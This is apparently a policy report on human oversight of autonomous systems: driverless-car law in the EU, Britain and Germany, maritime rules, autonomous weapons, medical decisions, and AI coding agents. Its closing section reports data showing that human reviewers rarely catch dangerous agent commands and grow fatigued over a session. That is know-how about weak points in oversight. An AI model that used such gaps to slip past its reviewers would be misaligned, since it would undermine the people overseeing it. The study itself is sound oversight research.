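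Removing the operator seems to have narrowed the gap in payment and explanation compared with Tempe, because the company couldn't point to an employee who had looked away. Blame is harder to assign, because without a driver prosecutors lose the person they find easiest to convict, and they may struggle to show that any one manager or engineer committed a crime. Having a safety driver there seems to do little for justice if she is convicted of a failure that her employer made much more likely, though some people would still see the lack of a driver to convict as a loss.

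The responsibility gap is likely to be narrowest when one company writes the software, owns the cars and runs the service. If a family buys a driverless car from one firm, with software from another, and has a local garage replace the sensors, the three businesses can blame one another after a crash. Strict liability can settle who pays first, but somebody still has to find out what went wrong.

A taxi company could also recreate the moral crumple zone among its remote assistants. If an assistant's wrong answer about a school bus led a car to hit a child, the log would show her name and answer, but might not show who decided how many cars she had to handle or how quickly she had to reply. Investigators should ask about both decisions before they treat her mistake as the cause.

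## Does the law still require a human overseer?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general requirement for human oversight. Article 14 requires it for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for sorting job applicants and safety components in some products. But the article doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, and its duties don't start until December 2027. Other laws cover driverless cars, and they differ on whether a person has to stand by.

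### What counts as effective oversight

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it in a safe state. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

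For most systems, Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, so a human on the loop is enough. The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The drafters evidently knew how to require human approval of individual decisions, but in Article 14 they did so only for these identification systems.

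It is less clear whether someone who is too slow to stop an individual error can provide effective oversight. Suppose software protects an electricity grid by cutting off a faulty line within a twentieth of a second. An engineer in the control room can't stop a mistaken cut, but after the first one she can switch to a simpler backup, which may prevent further mistakes. On a strict reading of "effectively", that isn't enough, because the first cut may already have blacked out a hospital. On a looser reading, it is enough that she can reduce the risk over the whole time the system is in use.

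The looser reading seems to fit the text better, because Article 14 adjusts oversight to the system's autonomy and aims to "prevent or minimise" risks. That reading would still exclude an engineer who has no backup and can only read the log. Careful design alone isn't enough, because people must be able to oversee the system during use, so Article 14 is stricter on this point than the system reading of meaningful human control. The survey submarine would be a hard case if the article applied to it, because the scientist can't reach the submarine for six hours. Courts haven't settled these questions because the duties don't apply yet.

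### Why most vehicles fall outside Article 14

Annex I of the AI Act divides existing product-safety laws into two lists. Section A covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and Article 14 can apply directly to AI safety components in them. Section B covers cars, lorries, tractors, civil aviation, railways and marine equipment. For these products, Article 2(2) excludes Article 14 and nearly all the other duties for high-risk systems.

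The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote Article 2(2) but kept this division and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. A driverless haul truck for a European quarry would normally count as machinery, so Article 14 won't apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

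Human oversight could reach driverless cars by a similar route. When the Commission writes detailed rules for Section B products, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, and according to the new regulation's preamble, those rules are expected to include corresponding requirements "in due course". For aviation, the preamble adds that this must not interfere with the existing arrangements for certifying aircraft. Taking a requirement into account may mean adapting it heavily for a car with no driver, so the AI Act itself can't be read as imposing a duty to supervise such cars.

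The two lists produce some odd results. Marine equipment, such as radar, is in Section B, but pleasure boats are in Section A. A self-steering yacht might therefore need human oversight under Article 14 when a self-steering container ship does not. Annex III, the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, includes safety components for managing road traffic. Software that controls a city's traffic lights could therefore come under Article 14 while a driverless taxi does not.

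Lawmakers originally planned to apply the high-risk duties from August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the 2026 regulation postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where equivalent product-safety rules can replace some of the duties for Section A products, and it may limit Article 14 in this way.

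### Britain's licensed companies

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A car doesn't travel autonomously while anyone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving", so a company can't make up for weak software by paying somebody to watch the road from the passenger seat or over a video link. Article 14, by contrast, requires a system to have people who can step in.

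Ministers must write a statement of safety principles for judging these cars. The principles must be designed to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without them. The first aim is more demanding than beating average traffic, but harder to measure, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers. Officials will probably have to rely heavily on tests of particular situations, such as whether a car slows down in time when a child runs out between parked vans.

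Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which would usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company is responsible for keeping the car up to the standard. It needs a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job.

The government can authorise two kinds of self-driving feature. With the first, a "user-in-charge" sits within reach of the controls but doesn't have to watch the road. The car may require her to take over, but it must give her enough time, drive safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. If she has ten seconds to take over at 70 mph, the car must handle anything that happens over about 310 metres.

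Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge generally doesn't commit an offence because of how the car drives itself. She can lose this immunity if she fails to take over in the time allowed, or if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to. The immunity covers only the driving, so she still has to stay sober.

The second kind of feature doesn't need anyone in the car who can drive. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" oversees the journey. The operator can be a company, and it doesn't have to assign a person to each car. It has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Parliament left ministers to set the required response times and staffing in regulations.

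Ministers can suspend a car's authorisation while they investigate a suspected breach, and a single traffic infraction is enough to justify action. A suspension also ends the user's immunity, so the rules must reduce the risk that people keep using the car without knowing about the suspension. Ministers can also require each company to nominate a person to take responsibility for the information it gives the government. This comes close to naming an answerable executive in advance, but the nominee is not responsible for how the company's cars drive.

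Most of the Act is not yet in force, because Parliament left it to start later. Ministers can't authorise any car until both Houses have approved the safety principles. When the Act passed in May 2024, Britain's Department for Transport said self-driving vehicles could be on the roads by 2026. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the whole Act into effect, and planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

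### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 28 July 2021, but a person called the *technical supervisor* must still be able to intervene in an emergency (*Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a newsletter from the law firm Luther). *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out what the supervisor and the car must be able to do.

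If a broken-down van blocks the road and the only way past is across a solid white line, the car has to stop in as safe a place as it can find and turn on its hazard lights, because continuing would break a traffic rule. It then sends the supervisor data about the situation and proposes a manoeuvre. If she thinks the manoeuvre is safe, she approves it and the car carries it out. She can also specify a manoeuvre herself, but the car must check it and reject it if it would endanger anyone.

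The car can refuse a dangerous instruction, which limits the harm a careless supervisor can do, but it can't prevent her from stopping it. She and the passengers can switch off the self-driving function at any time, and the car then brings itself to a safe stop. The law also requires her to respond to the car's signals and to contact the passengers after it stops itself. She doesn't steer, but a separate 2025 ordinance allows remote driving, in which a person controls the car from a distance.

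The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly, and the car must be able to drive without such attention. She is therefore in the loop for a manoeuvre she approves, but may know nothing about the rest of the trip. German lawmakers have left the decision to break a traffic rule to a person instead of the machine. That seems sensible, since drivers often have to judge when an exception is reasonable. But if a pedestrian steps into the road, the supervisor will usually find out too late to help.

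The requirement also creates a risk. The car needs a secure radio link to its supervisor, and it must stop if the link fails. If a city's mobile network goes down, every driverless car there has to stop at about the same time. Each may find a reasonably safe place, but together they could block streets that ambulances need. The British Act doesn't require a car to stop when it loses contact, although regulations could add such a rule.

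Germany's strict liability for a vehicle's keeper also covers driverless cars. The exception for events outside anyone's control generally doesn't cover software faults. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The supervisor is liable only if the victim proves that she carelessly neglected her duties, whereas German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault until he shows otherwise. According to the Bundestag's research service, lawyers still have to work out how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost.

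German companies have little experience of these rules. By May 2026 they had introduced few Level 3 or Level 4 cars, although many cities were running trials. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced that they would drop their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand. EU rules still limited approvals for fully driverless vehicles to small series of at most 1,500 vehicles per type each year.

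In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, an association of German technology companies, calls for lighter inspections of self-driving cars. It argues that because the cars continuously diagnose their own faults, a full check every 90 days is disproportionate and compulsory test drives are unnecessary. Bitkom's members would save money if the government agreed. Self-diagnosis can replace some routine checks, but it finds only the faults that engineers designed it to look for, while a mechanic on a test drive might notice an unfamiliar noise.

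### A master for every ship

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country must ensure that a qualified master is in charge of each ship flying its flag. The convention doesn't explicitly require the master to be aboard.

In 2023, delegates at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed that an autonomous ship should always have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. In June 2025, the agency's safety committee planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a compulsory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. Until a compulsory code applies, the requirements depend largely on the country whose flag the ship flies.

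A duty to intervene makes more sense for most ships than for cars. Two ships ten nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, will meet in 20 minutes. In that time, a master ashore could study the radar picture, call the other ship and order a turn. The Uber car in Tempe had less than six seconds. A master ashore needs a working link, but a radar picture and a new course take much less bandwidth than live video.

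### The UN regulation and American rules

The UN regulation on automated driving applies to vehicles and their manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the life of the automated driving system. They must also show that their tests are credible, keep monitoring the system's performance on the road, and fit equipment that stores safety data.

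The same UN forum amended about 90 older regulations so they still work for automated vehicles, including those without controls for a driver. The rules allow cars without a steering wheel but don't settle whether a country can require someone to supervise such a car remotely. Germany could keep its technical supervisor, for example.

UN News reported in June 2026 that the new framework would probably enter into force about a month after adoption. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but treats them as the start of an evolving framework, not as final proof that the technology is safe.

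In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, while the states mostly regulate how people use them. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish two kinds of human control in American policy. Direct control concerns how far a machine depends on a person, for instance whether the person can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance. In 2018 the federal transport department decided to stop assuming a human driver, which shifted the emphasis towards indirect control, though some states still required a safety driver.

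Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the federal standards, so no federal official has to approve a driverless car before it goes on sale. Some of those standards assume that a car has manual controls, though NHTSA changed its crash-protection standards in 2022 to accommodate cars without them. If a car does not meet another standard because it has no steering wheel or pedals, its manufacturer can ask for an exemption, which in 2025 covered at most 2,500 cars a year. By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed a general law on driverless cars.

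California requires companies to get a permit before they run cars without drivers. Its 2018 regulations allowed cars without manual controls if they met the federal standards or had an exemption. They also provided for a communication link between passengers and remote staff. That link and the newer 30-second limit for answering first responders ensure that someone can be reached, but they don't require anyone to watch each car. The state controls the driving mainly through the permit, which it used to take Waymo off California freeways.

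### The rules compared

The table covers a requirement for a person to oversee the system while it works. "Liable" here means liable to pay for injuries.

| Rules | Is a human overseer compulsory? | Where? | With what power? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Yes, for the high-risk systems it covers directly | Anywhere | To disregard, override or stop the system, as appropriate | Depends on other EU and national laws |
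| Britain, car with no user in charge | No, but a licensed company must detect and handle problems | For ministers to regulate | For ministers to regulate | The insurer pays first |
| Germany, driverless car | Yes, a technical supervisor | Outside the car | To release manoeuvres and switch off self-driving | The keeper, even without fault; the supervisor if careless |
| UN regulation 185 | No driver needed in the vehicle; countries can decide on remote supervision | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
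| International Maritime Organization, principles of 2023 | Yes, a master | Aboard or ashore | To intervene when necessary | Usually the shipowner |
| United States, federal vehicle standards | No general requirement | Not specified | Not specified | Mostly depends on state law |
| California, driverless car | No one has to watch each car, but companies must answer first responders | Remote | To communicate | Usually the company, if it was negligent or the car was defective |

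### An overseer or a licensed company?

Britain and Germany chose different main safeguards for driverless cars. The German supervisor is most useful after a car has stopped. If a taxi pulls over and the passenger doesn't know why, the law requires someone to contact her. A person can also judge unusual situations, such as whether the driver of a broken-down van is about to step into the road. And if a supervisor approves a manoeuvre that injures someone, investigators know whom to question.

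But her approval can easily become a formality. If a company gives her too many cars, she will approve most manoeuvres after little more than a glance. After a crash, she could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of the managers who set her workload. She also can't correct a fault that the car doesn't report, such as a failure to recognise closed freeway lanes.

A licensed company can act on such faults by changing the software or withdrawing every car. It also has more money than an employee and more to lose. The British Act makes the company responsible for the car's continuing safety, which puts pressure on the people who can prevent the next crash. The ban on counting a car as self-driving while it needs constant monitoring also stops a company from using an attentive employee to hide the limits of its software.

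The company may still be a weak check on itself. It earns money by keeping its cars on the road, and officials depend on it for much of their information. Cruise's report to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged the injured pedestrian. Even with good information, officials may act slowly. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways nearly six months after seven Waymo cars entered roadworks there on one day. A British minister may find it even harder to suspend a car that thousands of families own and use to get to work.

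The British design seems better for preventing crashes, provided the regulator has enough expertise and is willing to suspend a popular car. A supervisor who usually gets an alert only after a car has stopped can't prevent crashes, however conscientious she is. The German duty is more useful for rescuing stranded passengers and clearing blocked streets, because it requires a person to respond.

A country can combine the two designs. Germany already requires a supervisor as well as official approval of the cars and the areas where they drive. British ministers could get most of the benefit of the German rule by writing response times and staffing levels into operators' licences. They should set those levels for a city-wide power cut as well as for an ordinary day.

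## When should a human decide even if the machine is safer?

Under British and German laws on driverless cars, human oversight serves mainly to prevent crashes and deal with their consequences. If a machine made fewer mistakes than any person, much of the reason for that oversight would disappear. Many people would still not want a machine to choose whom to shoot or when to turn off a patient's ventilator. Whether they are right depends on what purpose the human serves.

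### Five purposes of human control

In 2023 the philosopher Jovana Davidovic distinguished five purposes that meaningful human control can serve: safety and precision, responsibility, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability. She didn't ask whether a system without an operator could serve each one, so the answers below are this report's analysis, based on her categories.

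Davidovic thinks that, for safety, a human operator should be placed wherever evidence shows that the operator reduces harm. An operator might notice that a man the software classified as a fighter is carrying a carpet, not a rocket launcher. If tests show that the machine does better alone, safety is no reason to have an operator.

Other people can take on most of the operator's responsibility, since an owner can pay for harm and a named executive can explain it. Blame is harder to reassign, but even with an operator, there may be nobody who deserves it.

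Davidovic uses parole as an example of democratic engagement and consent. A prisoner should be able to challenge the risk score a program gives him, so he needs to know the reasons for it, and somebody has to hear his appeal. That person can hear it after the program has produced the score. An operator who approves every score might not help the prisoner at all, since the operator works for the state.

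Institutional stability sometimes requires only the appearance of control. Davidovic suggests that a self-driving service might keep a human backup because pedestrians trust it more, even if crash rates stay the same. A company could also earn trust without an operator, for instance by publishing its crash data. Hiring an operator for appearances is risky because people may feel deceived when they learn, after a serious crash, that the operator could never have prevented it.

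Dignity is the purpose of human control that a system without an operator has most trouble serving. On most of the accounts Davidovic has in mind, a human must make the final decision leading to a death. Designers, owners and regulators can't meet that requirement because they make their decisions too early.

### What is wrong with a machine deciding to kill?

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, put the dignity argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, when he was its expert on unlawful killings. He held that only a human being, who can deliberate and feel the weight of the decision, should decide to take a life. When an autonomous weapon matches a person to a pattern in its data, nobody considers whether that particular person should die, and the person can't appeal to anyone for mercy.

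George Orwell described such mercy in an essay on the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to shoot at enemy soldiers when one ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he didn't, because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than an enemy. A weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have killed the man, and its designers would not have counted that as an error. The designers could add a rule to spare half-dressed soldiers, but the enemy would soon take advantage of it.

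Most soldiers who die in war are killed without anyone thinking about them individually. A gunner who fires shells at a point on the map ten kilometres away doesn't know who is there. If dignity requires somebody to think about each victim, it rules out most artillery as well. A defender of the dignity argument could reply that an officer at least chose to attack that place at that time, whereas an autonomous weapon may select its target hours after launch. That difference is real, but it would matter very little to the soldier being shelled. The argument is more convincing where a person would otherwise have seen the target, as Orwell did.

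People who reject the dignity argument usually say that saving lives matters more. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they don't shoot out of fear or anger. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks and wrongly kills 20 civilians if soldiers approve each attack, but only 12 if the weapons decide alone. Requiring approval then leads to eight more civilian deaths. The dignity argument mainly protects the fighters whom the army means to kill, but the additional deaths are among bystanders, who would probably choose the lower risk.

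These figures are invented, and there seems to be no public evidence that autonomous weapons distinguish civilians from fighters better than soldiers do in the same conditions. Weapons that make fewer errors per attack can also kill more civilians in total if they are used more often. If automation lets the army carry out 2,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the better weapons will wrongly kill 24 civilians, four more than the soldiers would have. American planners expect such an increase. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the revised US targeting doctrine says that AI will "increase the tempo of operations".

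### Twelve seconds to decide

Missile defence is a hard case for anyone who wants a human to make every decision to fire. A ship's radar can't see beyond the horizon, so a missile that flies just above the waves appears late. With heights in metres, the range at which the radar can first detect it is roughly

range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

For a radar 25 metres above the sea and a missile at four metres, that is 4.12 × (5 + 2), or about 29 kilometres. If the missile flies at 900 metres a second, between two and three times the speed of sound, it arrives 32 seconds after it first appears. (The speeds and heights here are assumptions, not data on any real weapon.)

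The crew has less time than that. Suppose the ship's missile averages 600 metres a second and must hit the incoming one at least five kilometres away. It needs about eight seconds to fly that far. The incoming missile reaches that point about 26 seconds after it appears, so the ship must fire within 18 seconds. If the radar needs six seconds to confirm the target, the operator has 12 seconds left. If four missiles arrive together, she has three seconds for each.

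For this reason, many of these systems have an automatic mode, which fires without approval at any target within limits the crew has set in advance, for instance on speed, height and course. An incoming missile has no people aboard, so shooting it down violates no one's dignity, while waiting for approval could get sailors killed.

A radar shows only a moving object, which may be an aircraft full of people. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied failures in which such systems brought down airliners or friendly military aircraft. They found that as machines took over more of the work, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them a role that was "minimal but impossibly complex". The machines worked too fast, and their tasks were too complicated, for operators to deliberate over individual targets. Bode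 and Watts conclude that human control in some of these decisions had become effectively meaningless.

In one of their cases, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members misread the data and reported that it was descending towards them. In another case, from March 2003, an American Patriot battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The battery's crew didn't catch the mistake and fired, killing both airmen.

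Bode and Watts want international law to set three conditions for each targeting decision. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. She should also be able to call off the attack. Nobody can seriously question the machine's choice in three seconds, so these conditions, applied strictly, would seem to rule out the automatic mode when the ship needs it most.

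A narrower rule might work better. The crew could let the system fire automatically only at very fast objects and require approval for slower ones. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so an object at 900 metres a second is very unlikely to be one. If the incoming missile flew at 300 metres a second, the operator in the example would have about 65 seconds. This rule would protect friendly fighter jets less, since they can fly faster than sound. More time doesn't guarantee a good decision either, since the *Vincennes* crew had several minutes and still shot down an airliner.

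### What governments have agreed to

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that weapons undergo rigorous, realistic testing, and that their design leave the people in charge of them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Michael Horowitz, who had written about meaningful human control with Scharre, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy at the time. He told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

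The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reports that the directive exempts certain defensive systems that an operator supervises, including those that protect uncrewed vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. A similar distinction between targeting equipment and targeting people makes missile defence easier to accept.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the update is meant to make sure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That is weaker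 than requiring human judgement about each target, because a weapon can follow a commander's order and still choose whom to attack.

The revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it, describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions (in the loop) to ones in which AI initiates them while a human monitors (on the loop). It says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems" but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing current systems, so this can be consistent with the doctrine's description of future ones.

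According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's defence ministry still uses the term "meaningful human control" and says it can come through "context-appropriate human involvement". That could mean approving each shot or setting limits before the weapon is launched.

UN talks on killer robots ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 parties to the convention that hosts the talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

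WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports a statement from the International Committee of the Red Cross that states should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. A treaty with only this rule would leave the ship's crew unsure of the law. Intercepting a missile is not a decision to kill anyone, but it becomes a matter of life and death if the missile turns out to be an airliner. The drafters would have to specify whether the rule covers weapons aimed at objects.

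### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments argued over a treaty, Anthropic, the American supplier of Claude AI, tried to set a limit by contract. It loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account based on a court opinion. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. In March he designated it a supply-chain risk, which blocked it from certain military contracts.

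The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued AI models aren't reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon said private companies shouldn't constrain military action. Anthropic's objection, as reported, concerned safety and not dignity, so a sufficiently reliable model could in principle resolve that objection.

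The Pentagon's objection concerned who should decide, which falls under Davidovic's democratic purpose. It has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Yet a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail at a task has a good reason not to sell it for that use, and the government can look for another supplier. When Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March, she wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

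The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law, finding that the Pentagon had ample support for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Anthropic asked that court on 13 October to reconsider, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

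Neither ruling settles whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, because the cases concerned free speech, fair procedure and procurement law. Trump's June memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. A supplier's refusal is therefore an uncertain way to keep a human in the decision to kill.

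### Turning off the ventilator

Davidovic gives end-of-life care as a civilian example where people may want a human to decide, for the sake of dignity. European data-protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them.

Suppose a woman is unconscious after her heart stopped, and a program predicts whether patients like her will wake up. The program is wrong in three cases out of 100, and her doctors are wrong in five. If the only question were whether she will wake, the hospital should rely on the program. But she might wake with severe brain damage, and some people would want treatment to continue in that case while others wouldn't. A better prediction can't settle whether to continue her treatment, so her doctors can use the program's prediction and still ask her husband what she would have wanted.

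A program might be better at answering that question too. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies in which relatives and other representatives guessed what treatment patients would want, and found that they were right about 68% of the time. If a program that had read each patient's letters and messages could reach 75%, letting it decide would follow the wishes of seven more patients in every 100. The woman might still want her husband to decide, knowing that he could get it wrong. If so, it is hard to see why the hospital should overrule her, since she accepted the extra risk for herself.

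She could also have signed an instruction years earlier to stop treatment in certain circumstances. A doctor who turned off the ventilator would then be carrying out her decision. So respect for her dignity depends on whether the decision was hers, or came from someone she trusted to make it, rather than on who makes the last decision before she dies.

Withdrawing life support resembles killing in war in some important ways. Both are deliberate, irreversible decisions about whether a particular person should go on living. The family may reasonably want to speak to a person who thought about the decision. But a targeted soldier hasn't agreed to let anyone decide for him, and the person who decides isn't trying to serve his interests.

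Steering a car is different from both. It consists of constant small corrections, and hardly any of them are decisions about whether somebody should live. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, it is usually because the software failed to recognise her or predict where she would walk, not because of a decision to let her die. She has much more reason to care whether the car brakes in time than whether a person or a computer is steering.

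### Is a human decision worth extra deaths?

The best argument against letting a human decide when the machine would save more lives is that the people who die usually didn't agree to it. The patient risks her own life, but a passenger who insists on a human driver endangers pedestrians, and an army that insists on human approval endangers villagers. Human approval may also add very little, because an officer who has to approve targets quickly may defer to the machine as readily as Dratsch's radiologists did. The villagers then bear the extra risk even though nobody has really considered the people she kills.

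The best argument for leaving the decision to a human is that a human can refuse. In August 1991, during an attempted coup in Moscow, officers of the KGB's Alpha Group declined to storm the Russian parliament building, where thousands of civilians had gathered outside. The coup collapsed soon afterwards. An autonomous force would have attacked on the orders of whoever controlled it, unless its designers had foreseen the situation. Leaders are constrained when they need many people's cooperation to kill, and tests of a weapon's accuracy cannot measure that constraint. A single refusal could save more lives than the more accurate weapon saves in thousands of ordinary attacks. But the ability to refuse protects people only if those who approve attacks know whom they are attacking and can refuse without facing ruin.

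Human decisions and safer machines can sometimes be combined. An army could require a soldier's approval for every attack and also program the weapon not to fire if it detects civilians. If this prevented 12 of the 20 wrongful deaths that soldiers would otherwise cause, eight would remain, compared with 12 if the weapons operated alone. The army would miss some legitimate targets, and might lose some of its own soldiers as a result. Similarly, a hospital could continue treatment unless the doctors, the family and the program's prediction all support stopping. This works because holding fire or continuing treatment usually leaves time to reconsider. There is no such time when a ship has 12 seconds left to fire at an incoming missile, or when a car is about to hit someone.

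A human decision seems worth some loss of safety when the person at risk has accepted that loss, or when the decision is to kill someone deliberately and there is time for a person to refuse. It is harder to say how much loss is acceptable. If machines cut wrongful deaths from 20 to 12 per 1,000 attacks, an army could reasonably still require its soldiers' approval as protection against abuse. If machines cut them from 20 to one, the army could justify that requirement only if it believed that its soldiers' power to refuse saves at least 19 lives per 1,000 attacks, which nobody knows how to measure.

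## Can AI agents work without human approval of each step?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools for taking action, such as running code or sending messages. When a programmer describes a bug, a chatbot suggests a fix, whereas an agent can open the files, make the fix, test it and email the customer to say the bug is fixed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. This kept a human in the loop for nearly every step that could do damage. On several paid plans, Anthropic began replacing these requests with an automated check in August 2026. The user can still interrupt, so she is on the loop if she is watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five such roles for the user, from an operator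 who directs the work to an observer.

### Why users want to stop approving

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent frequently asks for approval. Suppose a developer gives an agent a two-hour job and goes to a meeting. If the agent needs her permission after four minutes, it sits idle until she returns. If she stays at her desk to answer, the job takes up two hours of her time. She also can't run ten agents at once, just as a mine controller can't look after ten trucks that keep needing help.

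Claude Code still typically works for only about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the longest stretches of work, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Users also allow the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

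That is plausible, but users mostly weren't interrupting to prevent harm. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next most common was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions are good evidence that users were watching, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

### How carefully people approve

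Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they can say no. But they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than plans that would do damage.

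To measure how well people check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

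Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the rest of this table follows from that.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it missed, so they did worse on the commands where their review could have made a difference. A person working behind this check has a *d* of about 0.05 in the override arithmetic used earlier for supervisors.

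Their refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have already approved so many.

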